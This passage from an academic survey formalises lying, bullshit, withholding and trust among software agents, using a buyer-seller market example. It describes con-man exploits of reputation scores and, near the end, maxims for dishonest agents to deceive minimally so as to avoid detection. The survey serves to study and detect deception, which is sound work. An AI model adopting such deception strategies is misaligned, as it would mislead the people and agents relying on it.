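Several of Heidenreich's tests are in dispute, and changing them changes the results. According to Don Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010), several philosophers had recently argued that lying does not require an intention to deceive. Their main evidence is the bald-faced lie. In one of Carson's examples, a student tells a college dean that he did not cheat. He knows the dean will not believe him, but he does not mind, because the dean punishes only students who confess.

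The same thing could happen in an online market. Suppose the platform penalises sellers only for false claims that they admit to. The buyer's agent has the workshop's records, and the seller's agent knows this. The seller's agent still repeats that there was a service, for the platform's log and without hoping to convince anyone. This satisfies $C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a \neg p$ but neither of Sakama and colleagues' definitions of lying.

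If bald-faced lies are lies, the definition that passed every test is too narrow. O'Neill's minimal formula would be closer to correct without the intention built into his operator. Whether they are lies matters less to the buyer's agent, which already knows there was no service, than to the platform, which has to decide whether the log contains a lie. Philosophers still disagree, and critics reply that the speaker of a bald-faced lie is not really asserting anything.

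Philosophers also dispute whether deception must be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception, while many others hold that Steffi has only misled him. On Chisholm and Feehan's view, the definition by Jones and Firozabadi would pass all of Heidenreich's remaining tests, and his verdict that no definition of deception was fully correct would no longer hold. Heidenreich calls the definition's lack of an intention requirement a minor problem because of this dispute.

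The traditional definition requires that the victim's belief be false. Heidenreich's list does not include this requirement, and neither do any of the six formulas. By O'Neill's definition, for example, Ibbieta deceived his guards about where Gris was, even though they went to the cemetery and found him. If the list also included this requirement, every definition would fail, whatever one thinks about intent.

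Heidenreich's review cites nothing later than 2013, so it does not cover the paper in which Sakama and colleagues introduced their causal definitions. These repair much of what he criticised. The 2010 formula for deception failed because it required a statement but did not require the deception to succeed. A similar formula now defines a half-truth. The causal arrow adds the requirement that deception succeed because of what the speaker did. When deception works by lying, bullshit or half-truth, the message itself is the evidence. The new definitions do not always require a statement, because an agent can also deceive by withholding.

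Deception by withholding still does not fit the tests. The seller's agent that says nothing about the worn gearbox gives the buyer's agent no evidence, and it need not intend to cause a false belief. To withhold $w$, it only has to want the buyer's agent not to believe that the gearbox is worn. But the definition of deception applies when the buyer's agent comes to believe that the gearbox is not worn. A seller's agent that only wanted to keep the buyer's agent ignorant would then have deceived it unintentionally. The stronger 2010 definition of withholding would rule out this unintentional deception, because it required the speaker to intend the false belief.

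The causal definitions also leave out falsity, so they too make Ibbieta a deceiver. It would be easy to add the clause $\neg\sigma$ to deception by lying, and corresponding clauses to the others. But then even someone with complete access to both agents' minds would have to find out whether there had been a service before they could tell whether one agent had deceived the other about it.

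## How does defining deception differ from defining trust?

The buyer's agent has to decide whether to pay before it can find out whether there was a service, and it cannot look into the seller's mind. It can still trust the seller's agent. One agent trusts another when it expects the other to behave in a certain way and is ready to rely on that expectation. Logicians have defined trust in several ways, and some of their definitions mention sincerity. If one of these already covers lying, the buyer's agent does not need a separate definition of a lie.

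### What trust consists of

Castelfranchi and his colleague Rino Falcone developed one of the most prominent accounts. On their view, an agent that trusts another to do something has a goal and believes that the other is able to do the thing, that doing it will achieve the goal, and that the other intends to do it. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, turned this into a formula. Suppose the two agents have settled on a price, and the buyer's agent $b$ trusts the seller's agent $a$ to send the machine. Let $\alpha$ be the sending and $\varphi$ "the buyer has the machine":

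$$\mathit{Pref}_b\,\mathit{Eventually}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; B_b\neg\mathit{After}_{a:\alpha}\bot \;\wedge\; B_b\,\mathit{After}_{a:\alpha}\varphi \;\wedge\; B_b\,\mathit{Pref}_a\,\mathit{Does}_{a:\alpha}\top$$

The first part means that the buyer's agent has a goal, since it prefers futures in which it ends up with the machine. $\mathit{After}_{a:\alpha}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible performance of $\alpha$ by $a$. A contradiction can be true after every performance only if no performance is possible, so the second part means that $b$ believes $a$ can send the machine. The third part means that $b$ believes the buyer will get the machine if $a$ sends it, and the last part means that $b$ believes $a$ prefers to send it now.

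Jones, in *Trust revisited*, omits the goal and the intention and reduces trust to a belief that there is a rule (the rule-belief) and a belief that the other agent will conform to it (the conformity-belief). The rule may be a regularity in the other's behaviour, the standards of a role such as mechanic, or an obligation such as a debt. If $E_a z$ means "$a$ repays the debt", the lender $b$'s rule-belief is $B_b O E_a z$ and its conformity-belief is $B_b(O E_a z \rightarrow E_a z)$. The lender can hold the rule-belief without the conformity-belief if it suspects that the debtor will not pay.

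When someone makes a statement, the rule is a convention about signals. Let $m$ be "the buyer's agent receives the message about the service":

$$B_b(E_a m \Rightarrow_s I^{*}_s\,p) \qquad\qquad B_b(E_a m \rightarrow p)$$

The rule-belief, on the left, is that in the institution $s$, sending the message counts as a signal that $p$ ought to be true. Jones compares this "ought" to the one in "the meat ought to be ready by now". If the meat isn't ready, something has gone wrong, but nobody has necessarily broken a duty. The conformity-belief is that if $a$ sends the message, $p$ is in fact true.

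The goal in Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of trust causes a problem when applied to messages. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, point out that if the action is telling $b$ something and the result is that $b$ believes the message, then $b$ trusts the speaker only if $b$ has the goal of believing the message. The buyer's agent has no such goal, since it wants to know whether there was a service, whatever the answer is.

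Demolombe designed his account for messages. His formula for trust in sincerity is one of six, which Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, set out together. In BIC's notation they are:

| Property of the seller's agent | What the buyer's agent believes | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | $B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset B_a p)$ | If it says $p$, it believes $p$ |
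| Cooperativity | $B_b(B_a p \supset C_{ab}\,p)$ | If it believes $p$, it says $p$ |
| Competence | $B_b(B_a p \supset p)$ | If it believes $p$, then $p$ is true |
| Vigilance | $B_b(p \supset B_a p)$ | If $p$ is true, it believes $p$ |
| Validity | $B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset p)$ | If it says $p$, then $p$ is true |
| Completeness | $B_b(p \supset C_{ab}\,p)$ | If $p$ is true, it says $p$ |

Trust in sincerity and trust in competence together imply trust in validity, because the two conditionals can be chained. In the same way, vigilance and cooperativity imply completeness. The converse fails, as in Amgoud and Demolombe's example of a doctor who merely passes on the diagnosis of a sincere and competent assistant. A patient can believe that what the doctor says is true without believing that the doctor has any view on it. Jones's conformity-belief about a message is the same as trust in validity,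 so it also leaves out what the speaker believes.

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, "being honest and reliable", or will reciprocate, even though it could gain by defecting. Many working systems replace such beliefs with a reputation score, a number that summarises an agent's past conduct from the evaluator's own experience or from others' reports. Herzig and colleagues compared several definitions of reputation on eight properties, and eBay's had only one of them, that the score results from a collective process. It does not represent the seller's abilities or intentions, the buyer's goal, or the circumstances in which the seller performs well.

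Logic can represent degrees of trust without reducing them to one number. Demolombe's *Graded Trust* treats trust as belief in a regularity and grades the belief and the regularity separately. This distinguishes a buyer's agent that is certain the seller usually tells the truth from one that suspects the seller always does, even though both might give the seller 80 out of 100.

### An attitude and an act

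Trust is defined by what the hearer believes, so every formula in the table begins with $B_b$, whereas $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p)$ consists of the speaker $a$'s message, belief and intention. The buyer's agent can therefore trust a seller that has never written to it, and the seller's agent can lie to a buyer that has no opinion of it. Castelfranchi and Falcone do mention the seller's agent's intention to send the machine, but only as something the buyer's agent believes.

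A successful lie involves both deception and trust. Suppose the seller's agent lies about the service to a buyer's agent that trusts both its sincerity and its competence. Because the buyer's agent trusts the seller's agent to be sincere, it infers from the message that the seller's agent believes $p$ ($B_b B_a p$), as it would under Arcol's built-in rule. Because it also trusts the seller's agent to be competent, it then believes $p$ itself ($B_b p$).

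These steps are one way to explain the causal arrow in $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p) \Rightarrow B_b p$. Silence can deceive in a similar way. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a guard who must tell the residents of a building when the elevator fails. If the residents trust the guard's completeness and hear nothing, they infer that the elevator works. Likewise, a buyer's agent that trusts a seller's completeness about worn gearboxes will treat silence as evidence that the gearbox is sound, and a seller that withholds the fault may be relying on that inference.

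Without trust in competence, the chain stops at $B_b B_a p$. Pearce and Uridia (2015), in *Trust, Belief and Honesty*, give the example of a used electrical appliance at a flea market. A shopper may accept that the trader honestly believes it works, then notice signs of damage and decide not to buy it. Leturc and Bonnet let an agent trust the sincerity of two sources that contradict each other, since one may be honestly mistaken, but not the sincerity of a single source that asserts both $p$ and $\neg p$. A definition of lying, by contrast, has no condition about competence. An incompetent agent that wrongly believes there was no service is lying when it says there was one, as Ibbieta was when he sent the guards to the cemetery.

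Trust can also be misplaced when nobody has been dishonest. Herzig and colleagues mention that during a postal strike, a seller may send a product without the buyer receiving it. In that case, the seller's agent was able to send the machine, intended to, and did. The buyer's agent was wrong only in believing that sending the machine would get it to the buyer.

There is a difference in time as well. A lie happens at a particular moment, whereas trust usually concerns how an agent tends to behave. The formula above for sending the machine is what Herzig and colleagues call occurrent trust, trust that the other is about to act here and now. They distinguish it from dispositional trust, which the buyer's agent can have before it wants to buy anything. It then believes that the seller's agent would send the machine under certain conditions, for instance if it had received an order and payment.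 For the intention, the condition looks like this:

$$B_b\,\mathit{Henceforth}(\kappa \rightarrow \mathit{Pref}_a\,\mathit{Does}_{a:\alpha}\top)$$

Here $\kappa$ stands for the circumstances in which $a$ is willing to act. Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust once the buyer's agent has the goal and believes that the relevant conditions hold.

The formulas in the table do not quite express a disposition. Amgoud and Demolombe assume that an agent always notices whether another has informed it of something, so the buyer's agent believes $\neg C_{ab}\,p$ until the seller's agent mentions the service. A conditional of this kind is true whenever its first part is false, so $B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset B_a p)$ holds automatically. The buyer's agent therefore counts as trusting the sincerity of every stranger that has told it nothing. Once the message arrives, trusting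 the sincerity of the seller's agent amounts only to believing $B_a p$. An operator like $\mathit{Henceforth}$, or the entailment in Demolombe's earlier workshop paper, comes closer to what people mean when they call a dealer honest.

### Trusting or not, lied to or not

Trust in sincerity and $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p)$ can occur together, separately, or not at all, because beliefs in BIC can be false and the definition of a lie does not constrain what the hearer thinks of the speaker.

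If the buyer's agent trusts the seller and the seller does not lie, the deal may go well. It may also go badly if a forged invoice has fooled the seller's agent, or if the seller's agent tells a half-truth about the January service.

If the buyer's agent trusts the seller and the seller lies, the agent comes to hold at least one false belief, $B_a p$, that the seller believes $p$. Whether the agent also believes $p$, the claim about the service, depends on how competent it thinks the seller is. Similarly, a lying trader at the flea market who convinces the shopper that he is sincere has misled her about what he believes, but perhaps not about the goods or anything else.

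A buyer's agent that does not trust the seller may receive a lie and ignore it, in which case the attempt at deception fails.

Finally, the buyer's agent may distrust a seller that tells the truth. Nobody has deceived anybody, but the seller loses a sale and the buyer misses out on a sound machine. Herzig notes in *A minimal logic of trust* that something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts judged many contact-tracing apps trustworthy on privacy but many citizens still did not trust them.

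A buyer's agent that does not trust a seller has therefore not concluded that the seller is lying. The position of the negation matters again:

$$\neg B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset B_a p) \qquad B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset \neg B_a p) \qquad B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset B_a\neg p)$$

An agent that has just met the seller may satisfy only the formula on the left, because it has no view of the seller's sincerity. The middle formula is true of an agent that expects the seller to be insincere, but the insincerity might be bullshit rather than lying. The formula on the right is the only one in which the agent believes that the seller holds the contrary belief a lie requires, and even this formula omits the intention to deceive.

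Herzig gives separate names to having no information about another agent, which he calls mistrust, and believing that it will act badly, which he calls distrust. For an action $\alpha$ and a goal $\varphi$ of the buyer's agent he defines them as follows, with $X$ short for "$a$'s doing $\alpha$ would achieve $\varphi$, and $a$ can do $\alpha$", and $W$ for "$a$ is willing to do $\alpha$":

$$\text{Mistrust: } \mathit{Goal}_b\varphi \wedge \neg B_b(X \wedge W) \qquad\quad \text{Distrust: } \mathit{Goal}_b\varphi \wedge B_b(X \wedge \neg W)$$

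The formula for mistrust covers more cases than his description of it. An agent that believes $\neg W$ does not believe $W$, so every case of distrust is also a case of mistrust, even when the buyer's agent has plenty of bad experience to base its belief on. His definition of distrust is also narrower than the everyday notion. It requires a belief that the seller can deliver, so a buyer's agent that thinks the seller is both unwilling and unable to deliver does not count as distrusting it.

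Primiero and Kosolosky, in *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness*, also use the words "mistrust" and "distrust", but for a different contrast. In their example, Bob tells Alice that her train leaves at five, having overlooked the new spring timetable. He also recommends a taxi to the station, knowing that the Underground is faster, because he wants her to miss the train and stay another day. Alice mistrusts the departure time as unintentionally false and distrusts the taxi advice as intentionally false. They object to writing distrust as a plain $\neg\mathit{trust}(A,B)$ because this formula does not distinguish a mistake from a deliberate falsehood. Since their notion of distrust includes the speaker's intention, it is much closer to suspecting a lie than Herzig's is.

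### The con man

Dishonest agents can exploit a weakness in numerical trust scores. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, by Salehi-Abari and White, describes a con man who cooperates $\theta$ times, then betrays his victim once. He repeats the pattern $C^{\theta}D$ indefinitely, where $C$ is a cooperative interaction and $D$ is a betrayal.

Salehi-Abari and White illustrate the pattern with Bob, who manages a flour mill, and Carol, who owns a bakery. Carol orders 50 kg of flour a day. After ten good deliveries she doubles her order, and the next day Bob sends poor flour at the usual price. Carol goes back to 50 kg, Bob goes back to good flour, and ten days later she doubles her order again. Bob can repeat this for as long as he likes. Salehi-Abari and White also report seeing the pattern on eBay, and give the example of a seller who ships 980 good microphones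 and 20 faulty ones a month and keeps a rating above 90%.

To test how scores cope, they simulated pairs of agents over 400 interactions. One agent was a con man with $\theta$ set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The other rated him with one of three published models, all on a scale from −1 to +1. The results for two of them, Regret and FIRE, were as follows:

| Good interactions before each betrayal | Score under Regret | Lowest score under FIRE |
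|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Regret takes a weighted average of past ratings that favors recent ones only slightly, so over a long history the result settles near the plain average, $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. For $\theta = 5$ this is two thirds, as in the table. FIRE discounts old ratings much faster. With the setting in these simulations, a rating loses half its weight every five interactions. A betrayal therefore lowers the FIRE score more sharply, but its effect also fades sooner. After a long run of good conduct, one betrayal lowers the con man's score by only about a quarter of a point, and he soon regains it.

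The third model, by Yu and Singh, updates the score step by step. A positive score $T$ moves towards +1 by a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance after each good interaction, and drops after a betrayal by an amount that depends on $\beta$. Salehi-Abari and White chose $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = -0.5$, so that trust would grow slowly and fall quickly. The con man still ended up with a trustworthy rating when $\theta$ was 20 or more. The update rule explains why. Once the score is above 0.5, a betrayal changes it as follows:

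$$T \;\leftarrow\; \frac{T-0.5}{1-0.5} \;=\; 2T-1$$

This doubles the distance between the score and +1. Each good interaction shortens that distance by 5%, so fourteen of them more than halve it ($0.95^{14}$ is about 0.49). A con man who has at least fourteen good interactions before each time he cheats ends every round with a higher score than the last, and his score approaches +1 even though he keeps cheating.

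Salehi-Abari and White's remedy is to let the two rates depend on the agent's record. After each betrayal the model adjusts them:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha\,(1-|\beta|) \qquad\qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \frac{|T|}{e}(1+\beta)$$

The first betrayal halves $\alpha$, so later good conduct earns trust more slowly, and it makes the next betrayal lower the score by more. Good conduct gradually restores $\alpha$, but the worse the record, the less it does so. Every con man ended up with a low score, and those who cheated more often got there sooner. After 400 interactions with a con man who cheated every twenty-first time, $\alpha$ had fallen to 0.00005 and $\beta$ to about −0.999. At these values, one more betrayal sends the score to the bottom of the scale. Salehi-Abari and White maintain that the con man can still earn forgiveness, but he would need very many good interactions.

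The simulations were simple, in that the con man never varied his pattern, though a clever one would, and no honest but fallible agent took part. A mill whose sieve breaks every eleventh day produces the same string of letters as Bob and gets the same score. Separating honest error from lying takes a richer model of the agent than one number. Yet the remedy works without a definition of deception, and such a definition would not have revealed the pattern by itself, because it applies to one act at a time. Using it, Carol would instead ask whether Bob believed the flour was good when he charged full price for it.

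An account of dispositional trust could have helped Carol too. Bob cheats on the day after she doubles her order, so she could replace her belief that he sends good flour with the belief that he sends it while her orders are small. Herzig and colleagues' $\kappa$ can express this condition. Regret, FIRE, and Yu and Singh's model record only that Bob sends good flour most of the time.

### Do trust logics make definitions of lying redundant?

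A logician who works on trust might object that definitions of lying add nothing, because trust in sincerity already contains the conditional "if $a$ says $p$, then $a$ believes $p$". When the conditional fails, $a$ has been insincere, which can be written as $C_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a p$. On this view, an agent that can reason about sincerity can already reason about insincerity.

Some trust logics go further and separate lies from bullshit. Pearce and Uridia compare two ways of tying trust to honesty. In the stronger version, if $b$ trusts $a$ about $p$, then $b$ believes that $a$ believes $p$. In the weaker version, $b$ believes only that $a$ does not believe the contrary:

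$$T_{ba}\,p \rightarrow B_b B_a p \qquad\qquad T_{ba}\,p \rightarrow B_b \neg B_a \neg p$$

A buyer's agent with the weaker kind of trust rules out that the seller is lying, but allows that the seller never opened the file and so has no belief about whether the claim is true. Trust logic makes the same distinction here as Sakama and colleagues do, between believing a statement is false and having no belief about it.

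The bare negation of sincerity, $C_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a p$, does not make this distinction, and it also omits the speaker's goal. It applies equally to a seller's agent that wants the buyer's agent to believe in the service, one that repeats the claim only for the platform's log, and a consultant who wants his client to think he is an expert.

A half-truth is sincere, because the speaker believes every word of it. Silence has no message that could be insincere, but trust logic can still treat it as a failure of cooperativity. If the seller's agent believes that the gearbox is worn and does not mention it, then $B_a w \wedge \neg C_{ab}\,w$ is true. A half-truth about how well the machine runs involves the same failure, since the seller's agent believes that it runs badly and does not say so. But the seller's agent fails in this way for every fact it believes and has not mentioned. Only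 the intention in the definition of withholding, $I_a \neg B_b w$, distinguishes the gearbox from those other facts.

An advocate of trust logic could add the intention to deceive. Herzig and colleagues allow preferences about what others believe or want, so their language can express that the seller's agent wants the buyer's agent to believe $p$. With an operator for communication, it could also express something close to $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p)$. But an advocate who made this addition would concede that a definition of lying is needed, since the trust logic would then contain one. Herzig's minimal logic cannot express goals about anyone's beliefs, because it keeps its formulas simple enough for efficient reasoning.

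More recent trust logics have moved further from the speaker. Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, define trust in a proposition as follows:

$$T_{\varphi}\psi \;=\; B\varphi \wedge B(\varphi \rightsquigarrow \psi)$$

The formula $\varphi \rightsquigarrow \psi$ means that $\psi$ is true in the most likely situations where $\varphi$ is true. A customer trusts that an Amazon vendor is good if they believe that the vendor has excellent ratings and that excellent ratings support the vendor being good. This allows policies, reviews and other evidence to count together. But the language cannot express who claimed what, or whether they believed it, because its single belief operator belongs to no particular agent and it has no operator for communication. Aldini and colleagues acknowledge that reviews can mislead, and mention a London restaurant that reached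 first place on Tripadvisor while serving fake food.

Their non-monotonic arrow $\rightsquigarrow$ could still fix the definition of a half-truth, which applies even after the seller's agent has disclosed the failed motor. Under this arrow, a service may support the conclusion that the machine runs well, while a service together with a failed motor does not. If the definition used $\rightsquigarrow$ in place of $\supset$, disclosing the failed motor would no longer have to count as a half-truth. But someone would first have to extend the logic to several agents with beliefs about one another.

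*A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a June 2026 conference paper by Costantini and Pitoni, adds trust to an existing logic of cooperating agents. A group gives each agent a single trust level that applies to all its actions, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Separate thresholds for each action then determine whether the agent can act on its own or whether the group should delegate or block the task. The logic's language has no operator for one agent telling another something. An agent that lies and an agent that makes mistakes can both be rated "low", and the group will then treat them the same way.

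For some decisions, a definition of trust is enough. A buyer's agent that only has to accept or reject one message can rely on trust in validity. If it trusts the message, it believes that there was a service. If it does not, it can refuse to buy without working out whether the seller is lying, bullshitting or mistaken. An agent that trusts the seller's sincerity does not need a definition of lying either, because it has already ruled out lies. But ruling out lies does not imply trust in sincerity, since the agent may still expect bullshit. Definitions of deception become useful when trust has failed and the agent wants to keep dealing with the seller, because a lie and an unchecked claim call for different responses.

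## How does an agent get from a definition to a judgement of reliability?

A definition of lying applies to a single message, but the buyer's agent mostly needs to estimate how reliable the seller's next message will be. To do that, it has to consider which kinds of speaker could have sent the message it received, how likely each kind is, and what each would say next time.

### One false claim, three explanations

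The following market is an invented illustration. Half of all machines had a service this year, and sellers come in four kinds:

| Kind of seller | Share of sellers | What it says about a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | 0.6 | The truth |
| Honest but fallible | 0.2 | What it believes, which is right 80% of the time |
| Liar | 0.1 | "Serviced" every time, although it knows the truth |
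| Bullshitter | 0.1 | "Serviced" every time, without having looked |

Suppose a stranger claims that its machine had a service. If there was one, a random seller says so with probability $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.96$. If there was none, the informed and honest sellers admit it, and the probability of the claim is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.24$. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the claim raises the buyer's agent's belief from 0.5 to

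$$\frac{0.96}{0.96 + 0.24} = 0.8$$

The buyer's agent buys the machine, and an inspection then shows that there was no service, so an informed and honest seller cannot have sent the message. The probability that the message is sent and there was no service is 0.24. Honest but mistaken sellers contribute 0.04 of this, and liars and bullshitters contribute 0.1 each. The seller is therefore honest but mistaken with probability 1/6, a liar with probability 5/12 and a bullshitter with probability 5/12.

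Now the same seller offers a second machine and again claims a service. Liars and bullshitters would say so in any case, and only the honest seller's words depend on the facts:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{6} \times 0.8 + \frac{5}{6}}{\left(\frac{1}{6} \times 0.8 + \frac{5}{6}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{6} \times 0.2 + \frac{5}{6}\right)} \approx 0.53$$

After one false claim, the stranger's next claim is almost no evidence if the buyer's agent doesn't know whether the false one was a mistake or a lie. If records prove it was an honest mistake, the agent should give the next claim a probability of 0.8, the same as the stranger's first claim. If they prove it was a lie, the probability is 0.5, the same as with no claim. If a serviced machine is worth €1,000 to the buyer and an unserviced one €600, the agent should pay at most €920 after a proven mistake, €800 after a proven lie, and about €811 if it doesn't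 know which it was.

With the definitions, the buyer's agent knows what to look for in such records. A forged invoice in the seller's file is evidence that the seller's agent believed the service took place. If the access log shows that the agent read a workshop report denying any service, and wrote to the buyer an hour later, that is evidence of $B_a \neg p$, and so of a lie. A log showing no access at all suggests bullshit. Singh's objection still applies, since an agent can read a file without believing it.

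An agent that only counts failed claims cannot tell a mistake from a lie after one purchase, because each is one failed claim out of one. After enough purchases, it could tell the fallible seller, a fifth of whose claims to offer a service fail, from the liar and the bullshitter, half of whose claims fail. It could never tell the liar from the bullshitter, because in this market they send the same messages.

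If the seller's second claim turns out to be true, a score based on confirmed claims rises, even though the probability that the seller is honest falls from 0.17 to 0.14. Liars and bullshitters claim a service every time, while a fallible honest seller claims one only half the time, so each further claim makes dishonesty slightly more likely, even when the claim is correct. Only an admission that some machine had no service would show that the seller is honest, because the dishonest sellers in this market never admit this, although a cleverer liar would sometimes do so for a cheap machine.

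### What a penalty can and cannot extract

So far it makes no difference to the buyer's agent whether the seller lied or bullshitted, since the next claim is worth 0.5 either way. It makes a difference once somebody can punish false claims. Suppose that a platform inspects every machine and fines a seller $F$ for a false claim of a service, and that making the claim earns the seller $g$ more than staying silent:

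- A liar whose machine had no service is certain to pay the fine, so it stops lying when $F$ exceeds $g$.
- A bullshitter pays half the time, so it goes on claiming a service until $F$ exceeds $2g$.
- An honest but fallible seller that believes in the service pays one time in five, and keeps speaking until $F$ exceeds $5g$.

With a fine between $g$ and $2g$, a proven liar's next claim that a machine was serviced has a reliability of 1, because the liar knows the truth and now has a reason to tell it. A proven bullshitter's claim still has a reliability of 0.5. A higher fine silences the bullshitter, but its silence gives no information about the machine. The fine can make a bullshitter useful only if the bullshitter can check the file and checking costs less than the fines it expects. A fine above $5g$ also silences the honest seller, whose claims were useful.

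A buyer's agent that can count on such a fine should therefore choose to deal again with a known liar over a known bullshitter that has no way to check its claims. The agent can't make this choice from a reputation score that treats liars and bullshitters alike.

### How a message changes the hearer

The buyer's agent in the example has probabilities to adjust. An agent that simply believes or does not believe needs a different rule for taking in a message. BIC has none, but van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, gives one in a dynamic logic of lying. His logic leaves the intention to deceive out of account, and what distinguishes a lie from other announcements is only that the speaker believes the content false. (Bullshit appears in it under the name "bluffing".)

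Two worlds are enough to model a lie. In world $S$, the machine was serviced and the seller's agent believes that it was. In world $N$, the machine was not serviced and the seller's agent believes that it was not. The actual world is $N$, but the seller's agent says that the machine was serviced.

| In world $N$ | Before the lie | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds compatible with the seller's agent's beliefs | $N$ | $N$ |
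| Worlds compatible with the buyer's agent's beliefs | $S$ and $N$ | $S$ |

The liar's beliefs stay as they were. The hearer stops considering any world in which the speaker does not believe what it said. With $R_a$ and $R_b$ for the relations that link each world to those compatible with an agent's beliefs, and $W$ for the set of all worlds, the new relations are:

$$R'_a = R_a \qquad\qquad R'_b = R_b \cap \big(W \times \{u : (M,u) \models B_a p\}\big)$$

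This update is the same whether the speaker is truthful, lying or bluffing. Only the precondition differs ($B_a p$, $B_a \neg p$ or neither), and the hearer cannot observe it. The hearer in this logic therefore assumes that the speaker is sincere, much as an Arcol agent does. In this example the hearer also comes to believe $p$, because the seller's agent is right about the service in both worlds and so counts as competent.

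A problem arises when the buyer's agent already has the workshop's records and believes $\neg p$, so that $N$ is the only world it considers possible. *Dynamics of lying*, a later version of the paper, distinguishes three kinds of hearer by how they respond in this case.

A credulous hearer believes everything it hears. The update removes $N$ and leaves no worlds, so the hearer believes every sentence, including contradictions, which violates the axiom $\neg B_b \bot$. A sceptical hearer accepts a message only if it is consistent with what it already believes, so it keeps $\neg p$ and ignores the claim. A belief-revising hearer accepts the claim and gives up whatever conflicts with it. It needs a plausibility ranking of worlds, including those it has excluded, so that it can switch to the most plausible worlds in which the claim holds.

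Van Ditmarsch illustrates boundless belief with the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever told a lie. A man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she assumes the computer is wrong, apologises and pays him the $800. The bank loses $500 even though she revises her beliefs consistently.

None of these rules would serve a buyer's agent well among strangers. Credulity fails at the first conflict, and revision lets any liar overwrite good evidence. Scepticism is safer, but it favours whichever message arrives first. If the liar's message arrives before the workshop's records, a sceptical agent accepts the lie and rejects the records. The rules differ in how they handle a conflict between a message and earlier beliefs, but none depends on who sent the message.

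After rejecting a claim, the sceptical buyer's agent still has to decide whether the seller's agent was mistaken, bluffing or lying. In van Ditmarsch's terms, the hearer takes the speaker to be mistaken if it believes $\neg p \wedge B_a p$, and lying if it believes $B_a \neg p$. But the hearer's beliefs may be false, so a hearer that has only beliefs to rely on can never be sure whether the speaker is mistaken or lying.

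An agent can be certain that another is lying when both know what the other can and cannot have seen. In an old riddle, Anne and Bill are each privately told a natural number, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne opens by saying "I know your number". Only someone with 0 could know that at the start, because the other number would have to be 1. Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has 2 or 4, and she couldn't know his number with either. He therefore knows that she is lying, even though he has never dealt with her before and has no score for her.

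An honest mistake can be just as easy to detect. Suppose Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, and Bill falsely replies that he knows hers. Anne has 2, so she thinks that he has 1 or 3. He could know her number only if he had 1, because her statement would then have ruled out 0 and left 2. So she concludes that he has 1, and announces that she knows his number. Bill can tell that she is sincere but wrong, because he knows that his lie misled her. He also learns that she has 2, because she could not have believed him if she had 4.

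A market could come close to these conditions if its platform logged who opened which record and when, and let every party see the log. That would give the buyer's agent the kind of proof assumed in the invented example. Without the log, the agent would have to rely on probabilities.

### Claims that the speaker half believes

The liars in the example know the truth, but real sellers are often unsure. An agent may claim a service even when it thinks one unlikely. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) call a claim a partial lie if the speaker intends to deceive and gives the claim a probability above 0 but below 0.5. One of their examples is a weatherman who sees a 30% chance of rain but forecasts rain because he wants the golf course to himself.

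Trpin and colleagues simulated a Bayesian agent that estimates a coin's bias by watching the tosses and listening to a liar's predictions. The agent adjusts its trust in the liar as the results come in. In the long run, partial lies left the agent more confident in false propositions than outright lies did. The researchers explain that an outright liar's claims nearly always turn out false, so the hearer soon stops trusting the liar and may even start to believe the opposite of each claim. Partial lies come true often enough to pass for ordinary error, which a weather forecaster could excuse by saying that no forecast is perfect.

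They offer this as a hypothesis for further testing, and whether it holds depends on how the liar lies. In the invented market, assuming the opposite of what the liars say helps nobody, because they say "serviced" whatever the facts are. Still, the hypothesis is a reason to doubt that the kinds of dishonesty that seem worst also do the hearer the most harm.

### The mildest dishonesty that works

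Sakama and colleagues nevertheless rank the kinds of dishonesty and derive degrees of trust from the ranking. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, such as not saying what one believes to be false. Because dishonest agents break these maxims, the researchers wrote six others for such agents.

Three maxims concern quantity. An agent should lie, bullshit and withhold information no more than it needs to reach its objective. If a salesperson can sell a product by lying that it is high quality, they should not also lie that it is valuable. Half-truths have no such maxim because a half-truth that includes more information conceals less.

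The other three rules rank the kinds of deception. An agent should never lie if bullshit will work, never lie or bullshit if withholding information will work, and never do any of these if a half-truth will work. The reasons are partly moral and partly selfish. A liar gets others to believe something it disbelieves, and people tend to resent lies more than bullshit. A smaller deception is also harder to detect and is punished less if discovered.

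The formal version of the rule that prefers bullshit to lies is as follows, where $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are logically equivalent and $\varphi$ is the speaker's objective:

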